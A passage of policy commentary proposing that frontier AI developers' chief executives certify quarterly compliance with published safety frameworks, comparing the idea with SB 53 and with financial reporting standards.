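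These difficulties are much smaller when the offence is a false statement or a missing procedure, because a regulator can prove either before anybody is hurt. Congress could require the chief executive of a frontier developer to certify every quarter that the company had followed its published safety framework, with penalties for knowingly signing a false certificate. SB 53 already forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it penalises the company rather than an individual. A signed certificate would give investigators a named person to question about the testing behind a release.

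The value of such a certificate would depend on the framework it referred to. A chief executive could truthfully certify that the company had followed a weak policy, or one it had rewritten the week before. Financial reporting has fewer problems of this kind because an outside body sets the accounting standards, so companies cannot change them to suit their results.
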